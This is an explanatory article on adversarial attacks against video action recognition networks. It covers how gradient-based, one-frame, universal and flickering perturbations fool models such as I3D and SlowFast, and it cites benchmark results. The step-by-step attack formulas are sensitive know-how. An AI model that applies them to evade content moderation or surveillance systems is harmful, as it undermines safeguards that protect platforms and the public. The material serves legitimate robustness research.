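# Adversarial attacks on video action recognition, and why one perturbation can work across many sports actions

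## Video action recognition and the attacks made on it

Video action recognition is the task of assigning a label, such as "basketball" or "diving", to a short video according to what the people in it are doing. Today's systems are neural networks, which learn from many thousands of labelled examples. An adversarial attack on such a network makes a computed change, called a perturbation, to a video's pixel values so that the network assigns a wrong label. The change is usually too faint for a viewer to notice.

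An attacker can compute a new perturbation for each video, or a single one that causes errors on many videos of quite different actions. It may seem surprising that one perturbation can do this, because a tennis serve and a basketball shot are very different movements. Researchers have measured the effect on datasets that mix sports with cooking, playing music and many other activities. No study seems to have set out to measure it across sports actions alone, so claims about sports are partly inference.

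### From file to label

*UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes a collection of YouTube videos, including many of people shooting a basketball. The videos run at 25 frames per second, measure 320×240 pixels and last about seven seconds on average, or roughly 180 frames.

A recognition system first decodes the file into frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The network takes a fixed number of the 180 frames at once, often 16 or 32, and this input is called a clip. Dataset builders often call the whole video file a clip too. The system picks the frames for its input at an even spacing, called the stride. Sixteen frames at stride 4 span 64 frames of the file, about two and a half seconds of basketball.

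The system then resizes and crops each frame. A common method is to scale the shorter side to 256 pixels and crop a 224×224 square, as Carreira and Zisserman (2017) did in training for *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*. The clip of the basketball shot is now a tensor, a block of numbers with four dimensions (frames × height × width × colour). For 16 frames, it has 16 × 224 × 224 × 3 entries, a little over 2.4 million.

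The network computes one score per class from this tensor, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. One clip covers only part of the video, so the system repeats the computation on other clips and crops and averages the results. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) uses ten clips per video and three crops per clip, and averages the softmax scores of all 30 views. The class with the highest average becomes the label.

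A perturbation that flips the label of one clip changes only one of the 30 sets of scores being averaged, so the label of the whole video may well stay the same. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) built a common framework for testing attacks on video classifiers because studies differ in clip length, stride, resizing and how they combine clips. They warn that a reported robustness figure can reflect these choices as much as the model's behaviour.

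### How the models handle time

Video action recognition models differ mostly in how they combine information across frames. The simplest method runs an image classifier on each frame and averages the results. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that this discards the order of the frames, so such a model cannot tell opening a door from closing it. One remedy is a recurrent network, usually an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which takes the features of each frame in order and carries a running state from each frame to the next.

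Image networks slide small two-dimensional filters over a picture. The filters in a 3D convolutional network also extend over several frames, so a single filter can respond to movement. C3D, an early example, takes 16 frames of 112×112 pixels. The extra dimension adds many parameters and makes training harder. To address this, Carreira and Zisserman built I3D by "inflating" an image network already trained on photographs. They copied each filter N times along the time axis and divided its weights by N. A video of one repeated image then produces the same output as the image did in the original network, and training on video starts from these weights.

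Two-stream models add a second input, optical flow, which estimates how far each point in the picture moves horizontally and vertically between frames. One network processes the colour frames, another processes the flow, and the system averages their predictions. With I3D in both streams, Carreira and Zisserman reached 74.2% accuracy on the Kinetics dataset, compared with 71.1% for colour alone and 63.4% for flow alone. An attacker who edits pixels affects the flow stream only indirectly, through the algorithm that estimates the flow.

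SlowFast also has two pathways, but both take ordinary colour frames. In a typical configuration, the slow pathway receives one frame in 16 and has most of the capacity. The fast pathway receives eight times as many frames, has an eighth as many channels and accounts for about a fifth of the computation. Connections feed the fast pathway's features into the slow one.

Video transformers use attention instead of convolution. In *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) split each frame into 16×16-pixel patches, and the network computes how much each patch should draw on every other. In the version that worked best, each patch draws first on patches at the same position in other frames, then on the other patches in its own frame.

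Many recent models keep the transformer and change how it learns. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) hides 90 to 95% of each clip, trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels, and only then trains it on labels. It hides the same positions in every frame, because otherwise the network could copy a missing patch from a neighbouring frame. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of hand movements with objects, this pretraining raised one transformer's accuracy from 32.6% to 69.6%. The pretraining needs no labels, and developers can build many systems from one pretrained network, which may also help attackers.

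Researchers still test all of these families. The 30 classifiers in VCR-Bench range from C3D to VideoMAE's successor and models that combine video with text.

### The datasets, and how much sport they contain

UCF101 has 13,320 videos in 101 classes, and Soomro and colleagues sort the classes into five groups:

| Group in UCF101 | Classes |
|---|---|
| Sports | 50 |
| Human-object interaction | 20 |
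| Body motion only | 16 |
| Playing musical instruments | 10 |
| Human-human interaction | 5 |

Sports make up almost exactly half of the classes in UCF101. When a study reports that one perturbation fooled a network on most of the dataset, a good part of the evidence therefore comes from sports videos, but the overall figure doesn't show whether the perturbation worked better on sports than on other actions. The videos in each class are also divided into 25 groups of four to seven, and videos in the same group can share a background or actors. Kay and colleagues count only about 2,500 source videos behind the whole dataset. Unless the researchers kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, an "unseen" basketball video may show the same court as a video used to create the perturbation.

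Kinetics-400 avoids that problem because Kay and colleagues took each of its 306,245 clips from a different YouTube video. The clips last about ten seconds each and cover 400 classes. The share of sports is harder to determine than before, and anyone who wants a sports subset has to decide which classes to include. The dataset does group related classes into lists, among them ball sports (25 classes), racquet and bat sports (8) and snow and ice (18), but the lists overlap, with "playing tennis" appearing in two of them, and the snow list includes "making snowman" as well as "ski jumping".

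The other two datasets contain almost no sports, which makes them a useful contrast. *The Jester Dataset* (Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, 2019) describes videos of more than 1,300 people performing hand gestures. Qualcomm's *jester dataset* page lists 148,092 videos in 27 classes, such as swiping left or right. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers filmed themselves acting out 174 templates, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", with objects they chose. The first version had 108,499 videos, and the second, Something-Something V2, has 220,847. The labels in these datasets depend on movement far more than those in Kinetics. In tests by Bertasius and colleagues, a transformer that never compares frames reached 76.9% accuracy on Kinetics but 36.6% on Something-Something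 V2.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists Sports1M, a sports-only dataset of more than a million YouTube videos in 487 classes. VCR-Bench supports Kinetics-400, UCF101 and Something-Something V2, but not Sports1M.

### What counts as an attack

Write x for a clip, y for its correct label and f for the network. J is the loss, the quantity that training makes small. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. If the basketball clip gets "basketball" with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if the probability drops to 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training lowers J by adjusting the network. An attack leaves the network as it is and raises J by adjusting the clip:

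maximise J(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

The perturbation δ has the same shape as the clip, so for the basketball shot it consists of 2.4 million numbers. The perturbation budget ε limits each number separately. Plinskiy and colleagues use 8/255 in their white-box tests, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. The sum x + δ must also stay on that scale. Changing one pixel by 8 has almost no effect, but the attack works because millions of such changes can all push the loss in the same direction.

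Some attacks add constraints to this formula or abandon it. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes attacks that perturb only selected key frames, and later ones that perturb only the most important regions within those frames. Other attacks restyle the whole video, which makes the change visible.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, as in the formula above. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t, say "diving", and minimises J(f(x + δ), t) instead. An untargeted attack can succeed by causing only a minor error. Kinetics has separate classes for "shooting basketball" and "playing basketball", and a two-stream network that Kay and colleagues trained confused the pair 32% of the time without any attack. Switching a video between these labels counts as a success, though few viewers would call the new label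 wrong.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither, but can send many altered videos to the system and learn from its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a different, accessible network and hope that it also works on the target.

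The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, or attack success rate, which is the share of attacked clips that the network gets wrong, normally among those it classified correctly before. Both VCR-Bench and *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026), a study of attacks in the physical world, define it this way. In VCR-Bench, VideoMAE labelled 76.7% of the Kinetics test videos correctly before any attack and 23.7% afterwards, averaged over the attacks, which gives a fooling rate of 69.1%. Counting every wrong label after the attack would instead give 76.3%, but almost a third of those errors were there from the start. Other measures, such as how visible the perturbation is, supplement the fooling rate.

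### Who might attack such a system

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to get a video past content moderation, or to change which action a surveillance or sports-analysis system recognises. They cite no actual case of any of these, so all three should count as hypothetical.

These attacks also differ in difficulty. An uploader who wants to evade moderation controls every pixel of the file, but probably has no access to the platform's model, and the platform may compress the video again before the model receives it. A person in front of a surveillance camera cannot edit pixels and would have to bring something into the scene. *Across Viewpoints and Time* tests this kind of attack with a computed texture that has to keep working while the object and camera move. It uses current models, including V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2, and some of its footage was filmed for the purpose.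 The sports case is the least clearly defined. An attacker would need access to the footage between the camera and the model, and a reason to want a serve or a dunk mislabelled.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" to mean two different things. Suppose an attacker has a basketball clip, a tennis clip and a perturbation δ that makes network f mislabel the basketball clip.

The attacker adds the same δ to the tennis clip and runs f again. If f also misclassifies this clip, δ has transferred across actions. A universal perturbation is one computed to work on many clips, including clips not used to compute it.

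The attacker can also give the perturbed basketball clip, without the tennis clip, to another network, g, which was not used to compute δ. If g also misclassifies the clip, δ has transferred across models, and f was the surrogate.

Neither kind of transfer implies the other. A perturbation could exploit a quirk of f that affects every clip f receives but that g lacks. It could also fit the outlines of one basketball player so closely that many networks misclassify that clip, yet still classify the tennis clip correctly when the same perturbation is added. A perturbation may also need resizing before it can be used on another network, since C3D takes frames of 112×112 pixels and I3D takes 224×224.

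*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) reports a recent attack that transferred across models. The attack used the public VideoMAE-Base network as surrogate and cut the score of AdaTAD, a system that finds where actions begin and end in longer videos, from 53.17% to 3.05%. The best earlier attack had left it at 14.17%. But AdaTAD is built on a fine-tuned VideoMAE, so it derives from the surrogate, and an unrelated network would be a harder test. The experiment also tested transfer between models, not between actions, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation made for a basketball video would also work on a tennis video.

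## How a perturbation is computed for a single clip

Attacking a clip of 32 frames at 224×224 pixels means choosing 4,816,896 numbers, one for each pixel value. Choosing them at random almost never works, so most white-box attacks use the network's gradient, which gives a useful direction of change for every number at once.

A basketball video from UCF101 shows how little this can take. An I3D network trained on that dataset receives every second frame from the first 64 and labels the clip correctly, with a probability of 72.5%. After one step along the gradient, which changes no value by more than 8/255, the same network labels the clip as a discus throw. A second attack changes only one of the 32 frames, and the label becomes a tennis swing:

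| Rank | Original clip | All 32 frames perturbed | One frame perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball, 72.5% | Throw discus, 26.6% | Tennis swing, 49.7% |
| 2 | Tennis swing, 21.2% | Hammering, 24.4% | Basketball, 42.5% |
| 3 | Volleyball spiking, 3.6% | Tennis swing, 15.5% | Volleyball spiking, 4.0% |
| 4 | Soccer juggling, 1.2% | Hula hoop, 8.2% | Soccer juggling, 1.4% |
| 5 | Table tennis shot, 0.7% | Javelin throw, 5.5% | Table tennis shot, 0.9% |

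The attack on all 32 frames was untargeted, so it only pushed down the probability of "basketball". That label dropped out of the top five, so its loss rose from 0.32 to at least 2.9. The lost probability was spread over several labels. "Discus throw" led with barely a quarter of the total, and "hammering", which isn't a sport, was close behind. This example illustrates the method on one clip and one network, so it can't show how often the method works.

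### From the gradient to a perturbation

The gradient gives, for each pixel value in the clip, the rate at which the loss J would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training to adjust a network's weights, computes all 4.8 million of these rates in one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the discus throw above:

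δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each number in it with +1 or −1. Every pixel value then moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack can ignore the size of the gradient because the budget limits each value separately. Moving one value by less than ε doesn't allow another to move further, so even a value with little influence may as well move by the full ε. If the budget limited the total size of the perturbation instead, the attacker would do better to change the most influential values most.

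A single large step works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way, and in a neural network it often doesn't. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead. They called this the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

1. Run the network on the current version of the clip and compute the gradient of the loss.
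2. Keep only the sign of each number in the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε away from the original, or outside the scale from 0 to 255. Programmers call this clipping, which has nothing to do with video clips.
5. Repeat from the new version of the clip, for a fixed number of steps.

As a formula, starting from x₀ = x:

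xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α × sign(∇ₓ J(f(xₙ), y)))

Suppose one red value in the basketball clip starts at 120 and ε is 8, so the value has to stay between 112 and 128. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1, and their rule gives ten steps for this ε. If the gradient is positive every time, the value reaches 128 after eight steps and clipping keeps it there for the last two. If the gradient turns negative after six steps, the value rises to 126 and then falls to 122. FGSM would have moved the value to 128 in a single step, without correcting for the later change in the gradient's sign.

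For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues set t to the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, to avoid minor errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

In a comparison on 50,000 photographs, using the image classifier Inception v3, a single step cut accuracy in half even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but raising the budget to 32 lowered it hardly any further. I-FGSM did better at budgets below 48, and its perturbations were finer. None of these methods guarantees a wrong label.

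The same procedure is often called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that multi-step FGSM is essentially PGD applied to the negative of the loss. "Projected" means that the algorithm moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. When the limit applies to each value separately, this is the clipping in step 4. The main practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point within the budget and repeat it from many such points.

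Random starts matter because the loss has many local maxima, where no small change to the perturbation can raise the loss, though a better perturbation may exist elsewhere. To see how much these maxima differ, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The runs ended at very different perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were all similar. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD.

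If the CIFAR-10 result also holds for video, an attacker doesn't need hundreds of steps or many restarts, and the 20 steps that Plinskiy and colleagues use in VCR-Bench are probably enough. This is an extrapolation, since a 32-frame clip has 1,568 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

### Why such small changes are enough

A change of 4 or 8 on a scale of 255 is hard to see, yet it can make a model label a basketball shot as a discus throw. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a simple model, a linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε × m × n.

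Suppose that the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the weights of a score for the 32-frame clip average just 0.00001 in size. Changing a single value by 4/255 then shifts the score by about 0.00000016, which makes no difference to anything. Changing all of them gives

4/255 × 0.00001 × 4,816,896 ≈ 0.76

For the basketball clip, the network gave "basketball" 3.4 times the probability of "tennis swing", so the two scores were 1.23 apart before the softmax. If the linear score measured this gap, a budget of 4/255 would close a little over half of it, and a budget of 8/255 would shift the score by 1.51 and flip the label.

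Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on a linear score, because roughly half of the changes raise it and the other half lower it. If every weight in the example had a size of 0.00001, random changes of plus or minus 4/255 would typically shift the score by about 0.0003. The computed perturbation is no larger at any pixel, but it shifts the score about 2,200 times as much because all the small contributions have the same sign.

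The shift in the formula is proportional to the number of pixel values, n, only if the weights stay the same size as n grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) note in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that they don't. Developers usually give neurons with more inputs smaller starting weights to keep their output in a sensible range, and the typical weight shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with √n. A 32-frame clip has 32 times as many values as one frame, so by this reasoning the attacker can produce a shift about 5.7 times as large.

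The clip is still vulnerable after this correction. A neuron connected directly to all 4.8 million values would usually start training with weights around 0.0005, about fifty times the size assumed above. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root rule holds for most common architectures before training. In their experiments on images, it also held after training, though less strongly when training penalised large gradients.

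Real networks aren't linear, but many are piecewise linear, which means that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the network is linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a method to find every region on the straight line between two inputs, and used it to test this on small image networks. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

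Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the size of the gradient at the original image predicted a network's vulnerability very well. The two results may be compatible, because the starting gradient can be a poor estimate of how far the loss will rise and still have the right sign for most pixel values, and FGSM uses only the sign. I-FGSM depends on the starting gradient even less, because it computes a new gradient after every step. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations that pointed, overall, against the starting gradient.

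So the sum of 0.76 is not a prediction for I3D or any other real model. It explains why invisible changes can have a large effect, why noise of the same size fails, and why large inputs help the attacker. But all of this evidence comes from images, and the argument treats a clip as just a very large image.

### Attacks that change only a few frames

A network that labels videos also has to combine their frames, and an attacker can exploit how it does so. Perturbing only a few frames may be enough to change the label. This takes less computation than perturbing every frame and gives viewers less to notice.

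Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, which they believed to be the first study of adversarial attacks on video, tried this on UCF101. Their targets, typical of the time, combined an image network with a recurrent network such as an LSTM, and each clip had 40 frames. Instead of setting a fixed budget ε, they searched for the perturbation that minimises

λ‖δ‖₂,₁ − J(f(x + δ), y)

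The first term penalises a large perturbation, the second rewards a high loss, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The perturbation is sparse because the first term measures its size with the L2,1 norm, ‖δ‖₂,₁. This norm takes the length of the perturbation in each frame, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and adds up these lengths over all frames.

An algorithm that keeps the L2,1 norm small tends to concentrate the perturbation in a few frames and reduce it to zero in the rest. Suppose one perturbation has length 1 in each of four frames, and another has length 2 in one frame and zero in the others. The ordinary L2 norm, which treats the whole clip as one long list of numbers, is 2 for both. The L2,1 norm is 4 for the first and 2 for the second.

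The perturbation ended up mostly in the early frames. This makes sense for a recurrent network, because an altered frame distorts the network's running state, which can affect its output at later frames even if their pixels are untouched. In one example, the network labelled a bench press as lunges although the last frames had almost no perturbation. The effect does fade, and in another video the network labelled the final four frames correctly again.

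Wei and colleagues then fixed in advance how many frames the attack could change, always starting from the beginning of the clip:

| Frames perturbed, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

When the attack perturbed fewer frames, it had to change each one more, but it ran much faster. One step took 0.09 seconds for a single frame and 2.9 seconds for all 40. Another comparison supports the idea that the LSTM's running state spreads the effect. When Wei and colleagues perturbed 20 of the 40 frames, the LSTM misclassified every video, while a version of the network that averaged the frames, and so had no running state, misclassified 87.3% of them.

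They also computed a universal perturbation from the training videos and added it to the test videos. The network misclassified 95.2% of the perturbed videos. For this experiment they switched by default to the ordinary L2 norm and the first 20 frames, so the figure doesn't describe a perturbation confined to one or two frames. They don't give separate results for sports.

### Why one frame can be enough

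The sparse attack relies on a recurrent network's memory, which 3D convolutional networks don't have. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) looked for a different weakness in three of these networks: I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, a deeper network that splits up its 3D filters to save computation. They used ten test videos from each of the 400 classes in Kinetics-400. In each 32-frame clip, they ran I-FGSM on the first frame alone, then on the second alone, and so on.

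In I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than the frames around it. The weak frames were 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 in I3D, and 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29 in SlowFast. Hwang and colleagues traced both patterns to the way the networks reduce the number of frames to save computation.

I3D does this in its first two stages. The filters in its first layer cover five frames at a time and move forward two frames at each step, and a pooling layer then keeps only every second result, leaving eight results for the 32 frames. The filters also give most of the weight to the last frame in each group of five. The average weights for the five positions are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame has nearly 60% of the total. In the groups that remain after pooling, the fifth frames are frames 3, 7, 11 and so on, which are exactly the weak frames. A perturbation in one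 of these frames reaches the rest of the network almost at full strength, while the same perturbation one frame earlier or later has far less influence.

The reason some frames are more vulnerable than others is simpler in SlowFast. In the version that Hwang and colleagues tested, the fast pathway receives all 32 frames and the slow pathway receives only every fourth. The eight shared frames are more vulnerable because a perturbation in one of them enters both pathways, while a perturbation in any other frame affects only the smaller fast pathway.

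The first layers of ir-CSN don't skip frames, and the network has no such pattern. Even so, changing its least vulnerable frame gave a fooling rate of 75.4% at a budget of 16. Downsampling in time therefore explains which frames are vulnerable in I3D and SlowFast, but it can't be the whole reason why changing one frame in 32 can fool a network.

An attacker doesn't need to work out any of this from the architecture. Adding strong random noise to one frame at a time was enough to reveal the most vulnerable frame, and 100 clips sufficed for the search. Hwang and colleagues then attacked only that frame, with 30 steps of I-FGSM. For comparison, they also ran the sparse attack by Wei and colleagues on the same networks. Budgets here are on the scale from 0 to 255:

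| Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

These rates also show the limits of the linear example. One frame has 1/32 of the clip's values, so the shift of 0.76 would shrink to about 0.02 if all the weights were equally small. But the attack succeeded on I3D most of the time at a budget of 2. In real networks, some pixel values have far more influence than others, and the attacker can concentrate on those.

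The single altered frame is on screen for 33 to 40 milliseconds. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 viewers each original video and its attacked version in succession and asked whether they differed. Viewers reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. They noticed the change much more easily when the altered frame was shown as a still picture for two seconds, especially at the larger budgets. They also noticed the flickering attack, which shifts the overall colour of every frame.

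The last column of the basketball table comes from an attack of this kind. It ranks the frames by how strongly they affect the loss, then perturbs them one at a time until the label changes. For this clip, it stopped after the first frame. The two labels ended up much closer than when all frames were perturbed, at 49.7% for the tennis swing and 42.5% for basketball. The tennis swing already ranked second before the attack, so perturbing one frame only had to raise it above basketball.

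Video compression erased this narrow margin, and the network again labelled the perturbed clip as basketball, with a probability of 69.7%. Compression also lowered the original clip's probability for "basketball", from 72.5% to 51.6%. The attack did not account for compression, but an attacker who expected it could include it when computing the perturbation.

### One frame for many videos

I-FGSM needs only a small change to produce a universal perturbation. At each step, the attacker averages the gradients from many videos and takes the sign of the average. Hwang and colleagues did this for the most vulnerable frame with up to 1,500 videos, and tested the result on 1,000 others. With all 1,500, the perturbation fooled each of the three networks on more than 80% of the test videos at ε = 32. This budget is much larger than those in the table above, and makes the perturbation easy to see in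 a still frame. The larger budget is needed because one pattern is used for all of Kinetics-400 instead of being fitted to each clip.

Hwang and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one weak frame also worked well on another, so the weak frames in a network seem to have a lot in common. Computing the universal perturbation from all the weak frames made it stronger. With 500 or 1,000 videos, it fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 90% of the time, even though it still altered only one frame.

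In a live system, the attacker may not know where each clip begins, so a perturbation meant for frame 31 could land on frame 30 of the clip the network receives. Because the weak frames follow a repeating pattern, if the attacker perturbs four frames in a row out of every 32, one of them will always fall on a weak frame. With a perturbation computed from 1,000 videos, this method gave fooling rates above 70% for both I3D and SlowFast.

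### Later attacks and newer models

Both studies are several years old, and the networks they attacked are no longer the most accurate. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* traces how the attacks have also developed, from the sparse attack to AstFocus, a 2023 method that selects frames and regions at the same time.

The basic method still works on newer models. In VCR-Bench, which includes transformers such as VideoMAE, I-FGSM at a budget of 8/255 had a fooling rate of 93.0% across all models without defences. Plinskiy and colleagues tested only 100 Kinetics-400 videos, but the result leaves little doubt that a white-box attacker can still succeed on most clips.

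It's less clear whether newer models have weak frames. The three networks in *Just One Moment* are all convolutional, and the pattern in I3D and SlowFast depends on how each one skips frames. There's no obvious reason to expect a weak point at every fourth frame in a transformer that divides every frame into patches in the same way. But a network without that pattern can still be easy to fool with a single frame, as ir-CSN is.

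## One perturbation that works on many actions

A perturbation computed for one basketball clip can exploit anything in that clip, such as the player's outline, the court or the camera angle. A universal perturbation can't rely on such details, because the attacker must compute it before knowing which clips it will be added to. The sparse and one-frame attacks had universal versions that worked on most unseen videos. Other attacks were designed to be universal from the start, and the differences between their designs give some idea of what makes universality possible.

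### The objective for many clips

Suppose the attacker has N training clips, x₁ to x_N, with labels y₁ to y_N. The search is now for a single δ that solves

maximise (1/N) Σₙ J(f(xₙ + δ), yₙ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

The gradient of this average is the average of the clips' gradients. If raising a pixel's value increases the loss for half of the clips and lowers it equally for the other half, the effects cancel and the attacker gains nothing by changing it. The effects add up only when a change moves the loss in the same direction for most clips, which is why the universal one-frame attack needed such a large budget.

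The choice of loss also matters more than before. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an algorithm can raise the average by pushing clips that are already misclassified even further from the correct label. Lowering the correct label's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the loss, as much as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.09 on another clip, but only the second change is likely to flip a label. A loss that levels off reduces the incentive to keep pushing misclassified clips. Li, Neupane and colleagues use one in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. They minimise −log(1 − Q), where Q is the probability of the correct label. This is 2.3 when Q is 0.9 but only about 0.1 when Q is 0.1, so the algorithm gains little by lowering Q further on a clip where it is already low.

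### Why clip boundaries matter

Li and colleagues considered live video, where the recognition system cuts the feed into clips, often overlapping ones, and the attacker doesn't know where each clip begins. If the attacker repeats a 16-frame perturbation along the feed and a clip starts at the ninth frame of one copy, the network receives the second half of that copy followed by the first half of the next.

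The damage this does depends on how closely a perturbation is tied to a frame's position in the clip. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, measured this dependence on UCF101. It ran I-FGSM, the iterative single-clip attack, for each of the 16 windows that could contain a given frame, then correlated the perturbations the frame received, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning nothing in common. The same frame received very different perturbations at different positions. The average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.47 for adjacent positions, and 0.17 between the third position and the last.

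The usual remedy is to average over starting positions as well as clips:

maximise the average of J(f(xₙ + roll(δ, τ)), yₙ) over all clips n and all shifts τ

Here roll(δ, τ) moves the last τ frames of the perturbation to the front. A perturbation that does well on this average should work wherever the window starts. The three digital attacks described next all have a version that uses this idea.

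### The flickering attack

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes a perturbation with no spatial detail. It adds the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame, then a different offset in the next frame, which looks like unsteady lighting on screen. Each offset is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The paper's I3D network takes 90 frames at a time, so the whole perturbation has 270 numbers, compared with 13.5 million for an unrestricted perturbation of the same clip.

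Adding the same offset to every pixel in a frame severely restricts the attacker. To a first approximation, the offset changes the loss in proportion to the gradient summed over all 50,176 pixels. If brightening the player raises the loss and brightening the floor lowers it, the attacker still has to brighten both. The attacker can therefore exploit only the network's response to the picture's overall colour and to how that colour changes over time.

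Pony and colleagues look for the δ that minimises

λ(β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)) + (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ + δ), yₙ)

The loss ℓ compares the probability of the correct label with that of the most probable wrong label, and drops to zero once the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. After that, the algorithm reduces the two penalties, making the flicker fainter while keeping the predicted label wrong. In one run, the predicted label changed after 40 steps, and the lead settled at the margin of 0.05 by step 600.

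The penalties measure two aspects of visibility:

D₁(δ) = ‖δ‖² / 3T

D₂(δ) = (‖∂δ/∂t‖² + ‖∂²δ/∂t²‖²) / 3T

T is the number of frames, so D₁, which Pony and colleagues call the thickness penalty, is the average squared offset. D₂, the roughness penalty, discourages sudden spikes by adding the squared change in the offset from each frame to the next and the squared change in that change. β₁ and β₂ set the relative weight of the two penalties, and λ weighs both against the attack's success.

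The reported results use simpler measures. Thickness is the average size of the offsets, and roughness is their average change between consecutive frames. Both are percentages of the full colour scale, so a thickness of 1% is about 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

The two penalties work against each other. For one difficult video of a person juggling balls, penalising only thickness gave a flicker with 2.97% thickness and 4.84% roughness, while penalising only roughness gave one with 7.45% thickness and 2.20% roughness. Pony and colleagues found the second flicker less noticeable, although it was two and a half times as thick. A limit on the size of each change, like the budget ε, is therefore a poor guide to what viewers notice in a video.

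### From one video to all of them

The attack on I3D worked at every level of generality, but the strength it needed varied widely:

| One perturbation for | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| All videos of one class | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Videos of any class | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Videos of any class, from any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

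The second row is an average over 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 classes. Each class had its own perturbation, tested on videos not used to compute it. For the third row, Pony and colleagues computed a single perturbation from about 20,000 videos and tested it on 5,000 others.

The flicker for one class was 13 times as thick as the flicker for one video, but extending it from one class to all 400 added only about a fifth. Most of the added thickness therefore comes from not knowing the individual video. Thickness also varied between classes, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so the flicker for all classes was no thicker than many of those for a single class. If the flicker for a class relied on what sets that class apart, such as the rhythm of a tennis serve, it should be much thinner than one that has to work on every class. The small difference suggests a weakness in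 I3D that has little to do with the action on screen, and nothing in particular to do with sports.

The single-video perturbations aren't fully comparable with the others, because they only had to work on the videos used to compute them, while the others had to work on new ones. Roughness was also about 50% higher for all classes than for one class. And because a flicker can't contain shapes, it couldn't target a racket or a diving board even if that were the best way to attack a class. The small difference between one class and all classes may therefore partly reflect the kind of perturbation Pony and colleagues chose.

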